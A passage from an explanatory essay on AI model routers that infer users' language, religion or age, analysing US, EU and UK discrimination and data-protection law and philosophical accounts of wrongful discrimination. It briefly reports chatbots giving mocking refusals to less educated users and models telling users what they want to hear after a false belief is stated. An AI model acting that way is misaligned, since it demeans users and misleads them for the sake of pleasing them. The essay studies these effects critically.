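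Section 1981, which dates from 1866, is a better fit. It gives everyone the same right as white citizens to make contracts and enjoy their benefits, and a paid subscription is a contract. But it covers only intentional discrimination, chiefly by race. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must show that they would have been treated differently but for their race. A router that inferred users' race and used it to give some of them a worse model might violate Section 1981, but one that responded only to topics that happen to correlate with race probably wouldn't.

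### California's broader rule

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act is probably the state law most likely to apply to an ordinary chatbot. It entitles people to full and equal services in "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever", regardless of characteristics that include sex, race, religion, disability and primary language. Someone who wins can collect at least $4,000 per violation, so total damages could be large for a service with many users.

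In *Candelore v. Tinder* (2018), a California appeals court applied reasoning much like *Manhart*'s to an app. Tinder charged users aged 30 and over more for its premium service, allegedly because younger people had less money to spend. The court held that this could violate the Act, since some older users have less money than some younger ones. The decision doesn't imply that ChatGPT's age prediction is unlawful, because California allows some age distinctions, including ones that protect children.

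*Liapes v. Facebook* (2023) is closer to routing. Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman, said that Facebook hadn't shown her some insurance ads because of her age and sex. Advertisers could target these traits, and Facebook's own delivery algorithm allegedly used them too. The appeals court let the case proceed. It also rejected Facebook's claim to immunity under Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's content, because Facebook had allegedly helped create the unlawful targeting.

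Both courts decided only whether the complaints could go forward. The Act generally requires intentional discrimination, and the complaint in *Liapes* met that requirement by alleging direct use of age and sex. A router that labeled users as non-native speakers and gave them a different model could face a similar complaint based on primary language. A router that based its choice only on requests for definitions would be much harder to challenge, even if it misrouted far more non-native experts.

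### What federal agencies have changed

Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact since 2025. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which called for eliminating its use "to the maximum degree possible" and made its enforcement a low priority for agencies.

In employment, the main change so far is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026, which declares unconstitutional the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. Under the opinion, a practice needs only a rational connection to a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related. According to its announcement, the Office of Personnel Management has since removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from the federal government's own hiring rules.

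The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the agency was aiming for final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. No final rule had been reported by early December. The plan wouldn't change how other agencies apply the guidelines.

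In lending, the CFPB issued a rule on April 22, 2026, saying the credit law doesn't authorize disparate-impact liability, with an effective date of July 21. In May, fair housing groups sued over the changes. On August 7, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* also rules out discrimination claims under the agency's general power to police unfair business practices. Some former commissioners had wanted to use that power across almost the whole economy, which could have covered consumer chatbots. The agency will still bring cases of intentional discrimination in lending.

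Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* lists the Department of Housing and Urban Development among the agencies that have rejected or stepped back from disparate impact. The department's change in position doesn't overturn *Inclusive Communities*, which interpreted the Fair Housing Act itself.

Other departments have rescinded their disparate impact rules for organizations that receive federal money. The Justice Department published its rescission in December 2025. The Transportation Department announced on June 10, 2026, that its civil rights regulations prohibit only intentional discrimination, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department issued its rule on July 23, and it took effect immediately, without public comment, according to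 ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

The Education Department's change may matter more than the EEOC's planned one, though employment gets more attention. The department's disparate-impact rules were regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and national origin in federally funded programs. Congress never wrote disparate impact into Title VI, and the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue to enforce such regulations. If a public school's tutoring router served one racial group badly without anyone intending it, the school's students would now have little recourse under Title VI.

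Title VII is different because disparate impact is in the statute. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that neither an agency nor the president can repeal a law passed by Congress. Workers can still sue, and courts aren't bound by the Justice Department's reading. If the EEOC withdraws its guidelines, employers will lose an accepted way to prove that a test is valid.

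### The case for and against disparate impact

The administration mainly argues that the disparate-impact rule causes the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. Almost every hiring criterion affects some groups more than others, so an employer who fears a lawsuit has a reason to adjust decisions by race to even out the results. The Office of Legal Counsel gives New Haven's discarded exam as its example. It concludes that disparate impact is constitutional only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read a voting-rights law about discriminatory results as requiring a strong inference of intent.

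Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, disagrees. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that the law forbids only unjustified impacts, protects people of every race and both sexes, and lets employers keep any requirement that measures what the job needs if there is no less discriminatory alternative. She sees *Callais* as addressing a different problem, the deliberate use of race to draw an electoral district. In one of her examples, a trucking company turned away women because of a test, although many of them had already done the work successfully. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and in 2021 the EEOC used disparate-impact law to win relief for the women.

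The opinion seems to go further than the statute allows, although New Haven's experience shows that the risk of quotas is real. Congress placed the burden of proving business necessity on employers, while the Office of Legal Counsel presumes that most common requirements are justified. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court also imposed liability despite a finding of no discriminatory intent. The office replies that discriminatory intent was a serious risk in that case, since Duke Power introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect. After *Callais*, the current Court might accept that reply.

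Routers give both sides some support. The perfect router in the table fails the four-fifths test by a wide margin when the outcome measured is getting the brief model, so a rule based only on that ratio would punish a developer for giving people what they want. But a law that prohibits only intentional discrimination gives the developer little reason to check whether the cues a router has learned work equally well for everyone.

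Checking is difficult because developers usually don't know their users' race. Investigators who lack this data often estimate it from people's surnames and addresses. The FTC objects that this method has high error rates for racial minorities, and the accountant could object to the router on much the same grounds. Developers could instead ask a sample of users to volunteer their race, although the people who answer might not be typical.

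### State law and Colorado

States can still apply their own rules. According to National Law Review, a growing number of jurisdictions require bias audits of automated hiring tools or enforce their own disparate-impact standards, so companies that operate nationally may have to follow the strictest of them.

Colorado has moved in the other direction by replacing its 2024 AI law before it took effect. That law, the first comprehensive AI law passed by a state, would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. On May 14, 2026, the state replaced it with SB 26-189, which drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the new law is due to apply from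 January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it.

Colorado's new AI framework mostly imposes duties to disclose and keep records when an automated tool materially influences a "consequential decision" about a consumer. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Choosing between a brief and a guided explanation of mortgages probably isn't a consequential decision. It might become part of one if a lender's assistant also helped decide who got the loan.

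## What do European and UK laws say?

A company that routes users in Europe has to follow both equality law and data protection law. Equality law covers unequal treatment, much as US discrimination law does. Data protection law covers the company's guess about a user, so it can apply even when the guess is right and nobody gets a worse answer.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU equality law consists mainly of directives, which member states must write into their national laws. The directive on race is typical. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, quotes its definitions in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015). *Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favorably than another person in a comparable situation because of their racial or ethnic origin. *Indirect discrimination* means applying an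 apparently neutral rule that puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule passes a test of *proportionality*:

1. The rule has a legitimate aim.
2. The rule is a suitable way to achieve that aim.
3. The rule is necessary, meaning that no less harmful one would work as well.

Even a necessary rule can be unlawful if its harm is out of proportion to its aim. Direct discrimination usually cannot be justified unless the law makes an exception.

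The router that ignored whether users were native English speakers serves a legitimate aim, which is to give helpful answers. It is barely a suitable means, because it misroutes 38% of users overall, compared with 40% if everyone got the brief model. It would probably fail the necessity test if the company could also check for correct use of financial terms, because then the accountant would no longer be misrouted.

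### Accurate generalizations about men and women

The best-known European case on accurate generalizations is the CJEU's *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL* (2011). A 2004 directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but it let countries make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. A consumer group and two individuals challenged Belgium's use of this exception for life insurance. The court struck down the exception with effect from December 21, 2012, according to Pinsent Masons' *Test-Achats*.

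The result resembles *Manhart*, but the reasoning is narrower. The directive's goal was equal premiums, but its exception had no end date, so countries could have kept it forever. The CJEU didn't hold that every accurate generalization is unlawful, and insurers can still charge by age. In her opinion, Advocate General Kokott (2010) had advised the court to go further. She argued that insurers may not use sex as a substitute for the things that affect risk, such as people's habits and working lives, just because sex is easier to record.

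Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), car insurers may still charge more for powerful engines, even if men drive more of them, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. But they may not use a driver's height or weight. This distinction is close to Prince and Schwarcz's statistical test for proxies.

### Electricity meters in a Roma district

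The Bulgarian electricity company CHEZ normally installed meters 1.7 meters above the ground. In a mainly Roma district of the town of Dupnitsa, it put all the meters on pylons, six to seven meters up. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery there, couldn't read the shop's meter to check bills that seemed too high. CHEZ said it placed the meters there because of tampering and illegal connections, but offered no evidence of either because it considered them common knowledge.

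The CJEU left the final decision to the Bulgarian court but explained how to reach it. If CHEZ had chosen the practice because most residents were Roma, this was direct discrimination, even though the practice applied to everyone in the district. If ethnicity had played no part, the practice could still be indirect discrimination. According to a press summary from the European Court of Justice (2015), the practice seemed disproportionate even if there had been tampering, because it stigmatized a whole district and stopped honest customers from checking their bills. CHEZ agreed to lower the meters before the Bulgarian court ruled, according to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*.

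The judgment also made such claims easier to bring. A disadvantage doesn't have to be serious to count, and people of other ethnic origins can claim if they suffer the same treatment. So if a company gave worse answers to anyone who wrote in African American English because it associated the dialect with Black users, a white user who wrote that way might also have a claim.

### Who has protection as a customer?

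EU law protects fewer characteristics in the sale of services than in employment. The UK's Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, protects more characteristics in services than EU law does.

| Characteristic | EU law, employment | EU law, services | Equality Act, services |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes | No | Yes |
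| Disability | Yes | No | Yes |
| Age | Yes | No | Adults only |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | No | Yes |

The European Commission proposed in 2008 to fill the gaps in EU law on discrimination in services, but the proposal stalled because it needs every member state's agreement. Countries can go further on their own. Germany's equality law, for example, covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation in mass-market contracts.

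The CJEU has also read "ethnic origin" fairly narrowly. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a Danish citizen for extra identification because he was born in Bosnia. The court held that country of birth alone doesn't establish ethnic origin. A non-native speaker such as the accountant might have trouble proving ethnic discrimination for the same reason, since people of many origins learn English as a second language.

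The Equality Act also covers gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity in services. Its definitions of direct and indirect discrimination are similar to the EU's, and age is the only characteristic for which direct discrimination can be justified as proportionate. British judges applied direct discrimination law strictly in two older cases that courts still rely on.

- In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a swimming pool let people of pension age in free. Pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, didn't. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination.
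- In the *Prague Airport* case (2004), British immigration officers questioned Roma travelers more closely than others because Roma were more likely to claim asylum. The Lords held that this was direct race discrimination, even if the generalization was accurate.

Under the second ruling, a company that gave Roma users a worse model couldn't defend itself by showing that most of them preferred it.

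The Act also restricts treating disabled people unfavorably because of something that results from their disability. If a router takes spelling mistakes as a sign of inexperience, a dyslexic lawyer could get simplified answers that leave out the relevant case law. The company could try to justify the practice, or argue that it couldn't reasonably have known about the dyslexia. But service providers also have a duty to anticipate disabled people's needs and make reasonable adjustments.

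### When the guess itself needs permission

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the companies are based. It defines *profiling* as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their preferences and interests. Using a router to infer an account holder's preference type is therefore profiling. This is lawful if the company tells users about it and has a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the users' interests.

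The rules are stricter for *special-category data*, which reveals someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, among other things. A legitimate interest isn't enough to justify using this data. A company usually needs the user's explicit consent, although there are exceptions, such as for data the user has clearly made public. Sex and age aren't on the list, so using data that the GDPR treats as ordinary can still break equality law.

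Data can belong to a special category even if it reveals the sensitive fact only by inference. Case C-184/20 (2022) was about a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, including the name of a spouse or partner. Parts of these declarations were published online. The CJEU held that publishing a partner's name counted as processing special-category data because the name can reveal someone's sexual orientation.

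Later rulings broadened the restriction. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court held that it applies whether or not the inference is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to learn the sensitive fact. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the court held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data, even though customers may be buying them for someone else.

A wrong guess about religion therefore breaks the rules as easily as a right one. The court doesn't seem to have set a threshold for how strong an inference has to be. Almost anything people write slightly changes the probability that they belong to some ethnic group or have some illness, so if any change were enough, a company would need explicit consent to process nearly every conversation.

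### Is choosing a model an automated decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made by a computer alone if they have legal effects on people or affect them "similarly significantly". The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. A poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to a passage quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*.

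The court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions by default, so people don't have to object first, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. The exceptions are decisions that are based on explicit consent, authorized by law or necessary for a contract.

After this ruling, a company can't avoid Article 22 by arguing that its router only estimates a probability and a separate program picks the model. But Article 22 applies only if the choice of model significantly affects the user. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, the factors for judging significance include how much a decision affects someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes or discriminates against people.

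A chattier or more formal answer almost certainly doesn't qualify, but a restriction on medical information might. Suppose a router mistakes an adult patient for a teenager and switches them to a version that won't discuss maximum doses or drug interactions. If the label persists for months and the patient relies on the assistant to manage several medicines, the effect could be serious. The company could argue that the same information is in the package leaflet. No court seems to have ruled on a case like this.

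If Article 22 did apply, the patient could ask for an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer was denied a phone contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had used their data, and that a mathematical formula wouldn't be enough.

The existing GDPR still applies, but it may change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments that would loosen Article 22, which EDRi (2026), a digital rights network, opposed. An early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents member states, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on October 21, 2026, but Parliament still had to settle its own before the two could negotiate, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating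 stance on Digital Omnibus*. In *AI* (2026), noyb, a privacy campaign group, objects that the Council's text would presume a legitimate interest in using personal data "in the context of AI". That would make ordinary profiling easier to justify.

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed that law's limits on automated decisions, but kept stricter limits for significant decisions based on special-category data.

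### What the AI Act and Digital Services Act add

The EU's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer people's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. What someone writes isn't biometric data, so the ban doesn't cover a router that reads messages. The ban could cover a router that analyzes typing rhythm, which the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat as biometric.

The Act also has detailed rules for high-risk systems, such as those that assess students or job applicants. A general chatbot's router usually isn't high-risk, but a router in a school's tutoring system might be if it assesses pupils' level. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone these rules to December 2027 for most such uses.

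The same amendments matter more for auditing. A developer who wants to know whether a router serves Muslims worse than other people needs data on users' religion. The Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use special-category data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems, but doesn't require anyone to look for bias. Providers and deployers may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't work, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), lawmakers rejected the Commission's proposal for a looser standard than "strictly necessary".

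The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, is narrower. It bars them from targeting ads by profiling people with special-category data. If an assistant were part of such a platform, the company couldn't use a guess about a user's religion to choose ads, but this rule wouldn't stop it from using the guess to choose the assistant's tone.

### A router that infers religion

Suppose a router learns that Muslim users tend to prefer a more formal style, and treats questions about Ramadan as a sign that a user is Muslim. As in the earlier example, 1,000 of 10,000 users are Muslim, and 250 of them ask about Ramadan, as do 90 of the other users, so a user who asks has a 74% chance of being Muslim. Suppose also that 60% of Muslim users and 40% of other users prefer the formal style, whether or not they ask about Ramadan.

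Without the router, everyone would get the informal style, which suits 5,800 users. The router switches the 340 people who ask about Ramadan to the formal style, which suits 186 of them. The informal style would have suited the other 154. So the router gives only 32 more people in 10,000 the style they prefer.

EU equality law probably doesn't apply, because it doesn't cover religious discrimination in services. A user might still claim indirect ethnic discrimination if the cue mostly picked out people of a particular ethnic origin. In Germany, a user could also rely on national law.

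In Britain, the outcome depends on how the router works. If it labels users "probably Muslim" and uses the label to choose a style, this could be direct discrimination, including against the 90 people it wrongly labels. The 32 extra satisfied users would not be a defense. But a claimant would have to show less favorable treatment, which is difficult if the only difference is tone. That would be much easier to show if the formal answers also left out useful warnings.

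If the router has no religion label and responds only to the topic, a court would more likely treat this as indirect discrimination, because a quarter of the people affected aren't Muslim. The company would then have to show that such a small benefit justified any disadvantage, and that a simple tone setting wouldn't have worked as well. As in *CHEZ*, a court could instead find direct discrimination if the developer had picked the topic to find Muslims.

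The GDPR is the bigger obstacle. Article 22 probably doesn't apply to a change of tone, but the rules on special-category data don't depend on how much the answer changes. Labeling someone "probably Muslim" almost certainly requires explicit consent, even if the only result is a more formal greeting. Dropping the label might not be enough, since the Ramadan question can itself reveal the user's religion. The company could more easily justify using the question to answer it than storing it to set the tone of later conversations.

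To get valid consent, the company would have to tell users that it wants to infer their religion to choose a writing style. It could instead ask them which style they prefer.

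## What, if anything, is morally wrong with treating a person by an inferred type?

In Europe, it can be illegal to store a correct guess about someone's religion even if the only effect is a more formal greeting. In the United States, it is often legal to give some people less complete medical answers because of how they write. We therefore can't tell from the law which of these users has a moral complaint. Three cases help separate the possible complaints.

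- The accountant asks what "amortization" means and gets the right facts, but in the chatty, encouraging tone of a beginner's guide.
- A patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with their blood pressure tablets. The router takes the short, misspelled question as a sign that they want a simple answer, and the answer leaves out the risk to their kidneys. The patient wanted full detail.
- A user asks about taking tablets during the Ramadan fast. A month later, they ask about mortgages, and the answer opens with interest-free options. This is just what they wanted, but they never told the assistant their religion or agreed to let it guess.

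A perfectly accurate router would prevent the first two cases but not the third, so if the Ramadan user has a complaint, it must be about something other than accuracy.

### Everyone generalizes

The Harvard legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends generalizing about groups. In the 1980s, many American towns banned pit bulls after a series of attacks, and owners protested that their dogs were gentle. According to the Harvard Gazette (2003), Schauer thinks it is reasonable for safety laws to single out breeds that are statistically more likely to attack. He compares this with car insurance, where most people accept that rates depend on averages, according to Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004). The review essay *Generalizing Disability* says Schauer argues more broadly that classifying people is inevitable and can be desirable.

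If generalizing were wrong in itself, every assistant would wrong all its users. Even a system that asks users what they want has to assume that people who choose "brief" mean roughly the same thing.

People who differ from the average may still object to being judged by it. Hinsch's *Differences That Make a Difference* describes employers who hesitate to promote young women because more women than men leave promising careers for family reasons. This seems unfair to an ambitious woman who never considered leaving. She can accept that employers must generalize and still object to this generalization, or to how much they rely on it.

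### How much the user loses

The simplest explanation is that discrimination is wrong because it harms people. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a leading defender of this view, gives extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*. Suppose a router saves native English speakers 100 units of trouble but causes non-native speakers 60. The net benefit is 40 units, but if the non-native speakers' losses count double, there is a net loss of 20.

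On this view, the accountant has lost a few seconds and has almost no complaint. The patient has lost information that could protect their health. This is a loss even if they don't take the ibuprofen, but routing caused it only if a single model would have mentioned the kidneys.

*Wrongful Discrimination* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2025) focuses on socially salient groups, such as races and sexes. People who like brief answers aren't such a group, so misrouting one of them is normally just a mistake. Misrouting becomes a question of discrimination if it mainly affects, say, non-native speakers.

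One objection to the harm view is that a single person's contribution to a group's disadvantage is usually too small to matter. This objection is less convincing when applied to a developer, because one router can make the same mistake in millions of conversations.

Discrimination that seems wrong but harmless raises a harder objection. Suppose a sexist boss fires a woman and hides the reason, and she soon finds a better job. Lippert-Rasmussen can reply that the case shows the boss's bad character, not that the act was impermissible. A router has no character to criticize, so this reply doesn't help much with the Ramadan case.

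The Ramadan user may still have lost some authority over their own decisions. Philosophers use the term *paternalistic discrimination* for imposing a benefit on people because of a trait, without their consent. A ban on women doing dangerous work, for example, may make some women safer, but it takes away their authority over a decision about their own lives. The Ramadan user has lost far less of that authority, since they can still ask about ordinary mortgages.

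### What the user has chosen

Other philosophers think discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful. People who are stereotyped often complain that they aren't being treated as individuals. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson argues that people are individuals in the morally important sense because they shape their own lives through their choices. We should therefore give reasonable weight to evidence of those choices, if it is relevant and reasonably available, and leave room for people to choose differently in the future. Treating people as individuals doesn't require ignoring statistics, because true and relevant facts help us understand them.

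One of Eidelson's examples is an applicant to the bar who has a criminal record but has clearly reformed. Rejecting the applicant because of the record ignores what they have since made of themselves, even if former offenders are riskier on average.

A router that has seen only one message has little evidence about the user to ignore. But if the accountant has already discussed audit rules for an hour, and the router still routes them based on one request for a definition, it fails Eidelson's test. A permanent "novice" label would also fail, because it leaves no room for the user to change. The patient could make the same complaint if the router ignored earlier messages showing that they research every medicine they take.

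The test is harder to apply when a router counts the evidence but gives it too little weight to change the result. This happened in the earlier example with two groups, where one request for a definition from someone in group A was never enough. Eidelson's account doesn't specify how much weight would have been reasonable.

The Ramadan user probably has no complaint on this view. For many people, fasting is a choice that helps define who they are, and the router took it into account.

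Eidelson also argues more generally that we disrespect people if we give their interests less weight than other people's without good reason. This applies to a router's developer rather than the router itself, which doesn't weigh anyone's interests. Suppose the developer knows that patients with weak English get incomplete medical answers, but doesn't fix this because these patients bring in little revenue. That is disrespectful even if the developer has nothing against them.

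### What the treatment expresses

Hellman, in *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, argues that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans someone, whether or not prejudice is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this theory, one person demeans another by expressing disrespect for their equal status while having power over them. What an act expresses depends on history and convention. For example, firing people because they are women is demeaning, but firing people because of the number of syllables in their surnames is strange without being demeaning.

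By this standard, a chatty answer to the accountant is harmless. The same tone could be demeaning if the router used it for everyone who wrote in African American English, because people have long treated speakers of that dialect as less intelligent. The mocking refusals that chatbots gave less educated users in the early tests with biographies are a clearer case of demeaning treatment.

The simplified answer given to the patient could be demeaning if it implied that people who write like them can't cope with details. But it would be just as dangerous if it were polite, so Hellman's theory seems to miss the most serious problem. Critics make a related objection that if a tourist uses a word without knowing it is a slur, and nobody suffers, it is unclear that the word's conventional meaning makes the act wrong.

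Opening with interest-free options probably doesn't demean the Ramadan user. Many people would see it as considerate.

### Other people's assumptions

Sophia Moreau thinks discrimination can fail to treat people as equals in three ways. It can keep their group in a lower social position, deny them a basic good (something they need to be full and equal members of society), or deny them *deliberative freedom*. In *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*, Moreau defines this as the freedom to decide how to live without having to treat a personal trait, or other people's assumptions about it, as a drawback, and without always having to be conscious of that trait.

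Moreau gives the example of Craig and Mullins, a gay couple in Colorado whose local baker refused on religious grounds to make their wedding cake. Another shop then gave them a beautiful cake for free, with a rainbow across the top. Moreau suggests that the free cake didn't put things right because the refusal had already made their sexuality an issue in planning their wedding.

This gives the Ramadan user a plausible complaint. If they notice that asking about medicine and fasting has changed an answer about mortgages, they may hesitate to ask such a question again. Their religion would then make it harder for them to get medical advice, even though the guess was correct and the mortgage answer was good.

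If the user never notices, they won't hesitate. But Moreau also thinks deliberative freedom requires real options, so an assistant that left out ordinary mortgages could restrict the user's choice without their knowing it.

Moreau doesn't think we have a right to be free of every such burden. It matters whether the burden comes from our own choices or from other people's assumptions, how widespread it is, how important the affected goals are to us, and whether most people face it. Other people's interests count too. Making a Muslim employee work during prayer times may be wrong, but nobody has to pay for the same employee's pilgrimage. By these standards, the accountant has a weak complaint and the patient has a stronger one, especially if the patient can't easily see a doctor, because reliable medical information could then count as a basic good.

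In *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, Sangiovanni denies that deliberative freedom is a separate reason to object to discrimination. Other critics point out that whether a trait weighs on someone constantly depends on how often they are treated badly because of it. If the real problem is a group's low social position, a Christian in a mostly Christian country would have a weaker complaint than a Muslim there about the same kind of guess.

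### Can a correct guess be wrong in itself?

The possible wrongs so far have come from how someone treats the user. Basu argues in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* that a belief can wrong someone even if it fits the evidence and nobody acts on it. Basu's main example is a waiter who expects a Black diner to tip badly and cites studies showing that Black diners tip less on average. In another example, a security guard believes a customer has stolen her handbag but does nothing because he dislikes the store. Basu thinks the belief still wrongs the customer, since we care about what people believe of us as well as how they treat us.

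*Doxastic wrongs, non-spurious generalizations and particularized beliefs* argues that a belief need not be false or unflattering to wrong the person it is about. A hidden label of "probably Muslim" might therefore wrong the user even though it is correct. However, Basu doesn't say exactly which beliefs wrong people, so the argument may not extend to this label.

Enoch and Spectre argue in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* that beliefs in themselves never wrong anyone. They think the wrong is in something related to the belief, such as failing to look for more evidence. They imagine a recovering drinker who comes home smelling of wine because a colleague spilled some on them. The partner's confidence that the drinker has relapsed rises from 10% to 80%. The drinker would resent this almost as much as a firm belief.

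Basu and the philosopher Mark Schroeder argue that a firm belief needs more evidence when the moral stakes are high. Enoch and Spectre object that this doesn't explain what is wrong with a change in confidence that the evidence supports.

Routers make this kind of change. In the earlier example, a question about Ramadan raised the probability that a user was Muslim from 10% to 74%. If the change itself wronged the user, it would be hard to build a system that learned from the message without wronging them. This makes Enoch and Spectre's reply especially convincing for routers. But the reply doesn't excuse the developer, who still chose to calculate the probability, store it for a month and use it without asking the user.

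The table shows when each case would be wrong on each account.

| Account | Misjudged tone | Incomplete medical answer | Correct guess without consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm (Lippert-Rasmussen) | Trivial at most | Yes | Only if losing a say counts as harm |
| Neglect of choices (Eidelson) | If the router ignored signs of expertise | If it ignored signs that the patient wanted detail | Probably not |
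| Demeaning message (Hellman) | If it talks down to a mistreated group | If it implies that such patients can't cope | Probably not |
| Lost freedom or standing (Moreau) | No | Probably | If the user's religion becomes a burden |
| The belief itself (Basu) | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly |

### A single model also favors someone

A single model fitted to everyone's preferences usually suits the majority best, so giving it to everyone isn't neutral. Moreau calls practices that seem neutral but treat a dominant group's needs as normal *structural accommodations*, and argues that they help keep other groups in a lower position. If people with less schooling are more likely to want the steps explained, an assistant that gives everyone brief answers could be such a practice. Adding a guided model would then make the service more equal.

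Eidelson argues that respect can even require us to consider someone's background. If racial bias distorts the evidence in college applications, an admissions officer who ignores race will misjudge some applicants. Similarly, a router that knew the accountant's background would interpret a request for a definition more accurately, although in the earlier example using this information disadvantaged non-native speakers who really were novices.

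A single model has one moral advantage, since the developer doesn't have to label anyone. It also makes problems easier to discover, because users who get poor answers can compare their experiences.

In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) define *implicit personalization* as inferring a user's background from how they phrase a question and adapting the answer to fit. For example, someone who asks what "color" a football is probably means a brown American football, while someone who writes "colour" probably means a black-and-white soccer ball. They treat a lack of personalization as a possible fault, and suggest judging each use by three questions drawn from three schools of moral philosophy.

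- Consequentialism: does adapting the answer do more good than not adapting it, and for whom and over what period?
- Deontology: does using the person's background break any law or regulation?
- Contractualism: do people accept the practice after public discussion, and has the developer told users about it and asked for their consent?

The accountant's case raises few problems under any of these questions, while the patient's fails the first. The Ramadan case passes the first but fails the last, because the user never agreed. Deontology is about moral duties in general, so asking only about the law is a narrow reading of it. It would also make the Ramadan user's complaint depend on where they lived.

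Jin and colleagues tested the idea on language models that are now very old. They wrote matching prompts that suggested different backgrounds and compared the answers.

| Test | What they changed | Reported result | Their moral verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,650 questions about culture and opinions | American or British vocabulary | All seven models changed their answers | Good for the user |
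| 518 essay tasks | Standard American English, African American English or a second-language style | Quality differed in one of seven models | Bad for the user |
| Questions that attract misinformation | Whether the user first stated a true or a false belief | Accuracy fell by 7 to 9.5 points in six of eight models after a false belief | Pleases the user but harms society |

The first test measured how much the answers differed, not whether they suited the user's culture. The essay results look less reassuring than Jin and colleagues suggest. By their own significance threshold, their figures show differences in six of the seven models, although no style did worst in every model. The rewritten prompts may explain some of these differences. In one example, "Use specific reasons to support your answer" became "Why you say that?", which is less demanding.

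The third test shows that adapting to someone's own convictions can also go wrong. A person who thinks the earth is flat still needs a correct answer about whether vaccines cause autism. Jin and colleagues didn't measure whether users actually preferred the false answers, so the supposed benefit is an assumption.

### Considerations that several accounts share

Lippert-Rasmussen thinks the prospects for explaining all wrongful discrimination with a single principle are "bleak", and finds that the main theories apply less well to algorithmic discrimination than to typical human discrimination. But the theories overlap enough to give developers some guidance.

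The stakes matter on most of these accounts. The patient can lose more than the accountant, and almost everyone cares about the goal at risk, which is staying healthy. Hellman's account is a partial exception, because an act can be demeaning even when little is at stake.

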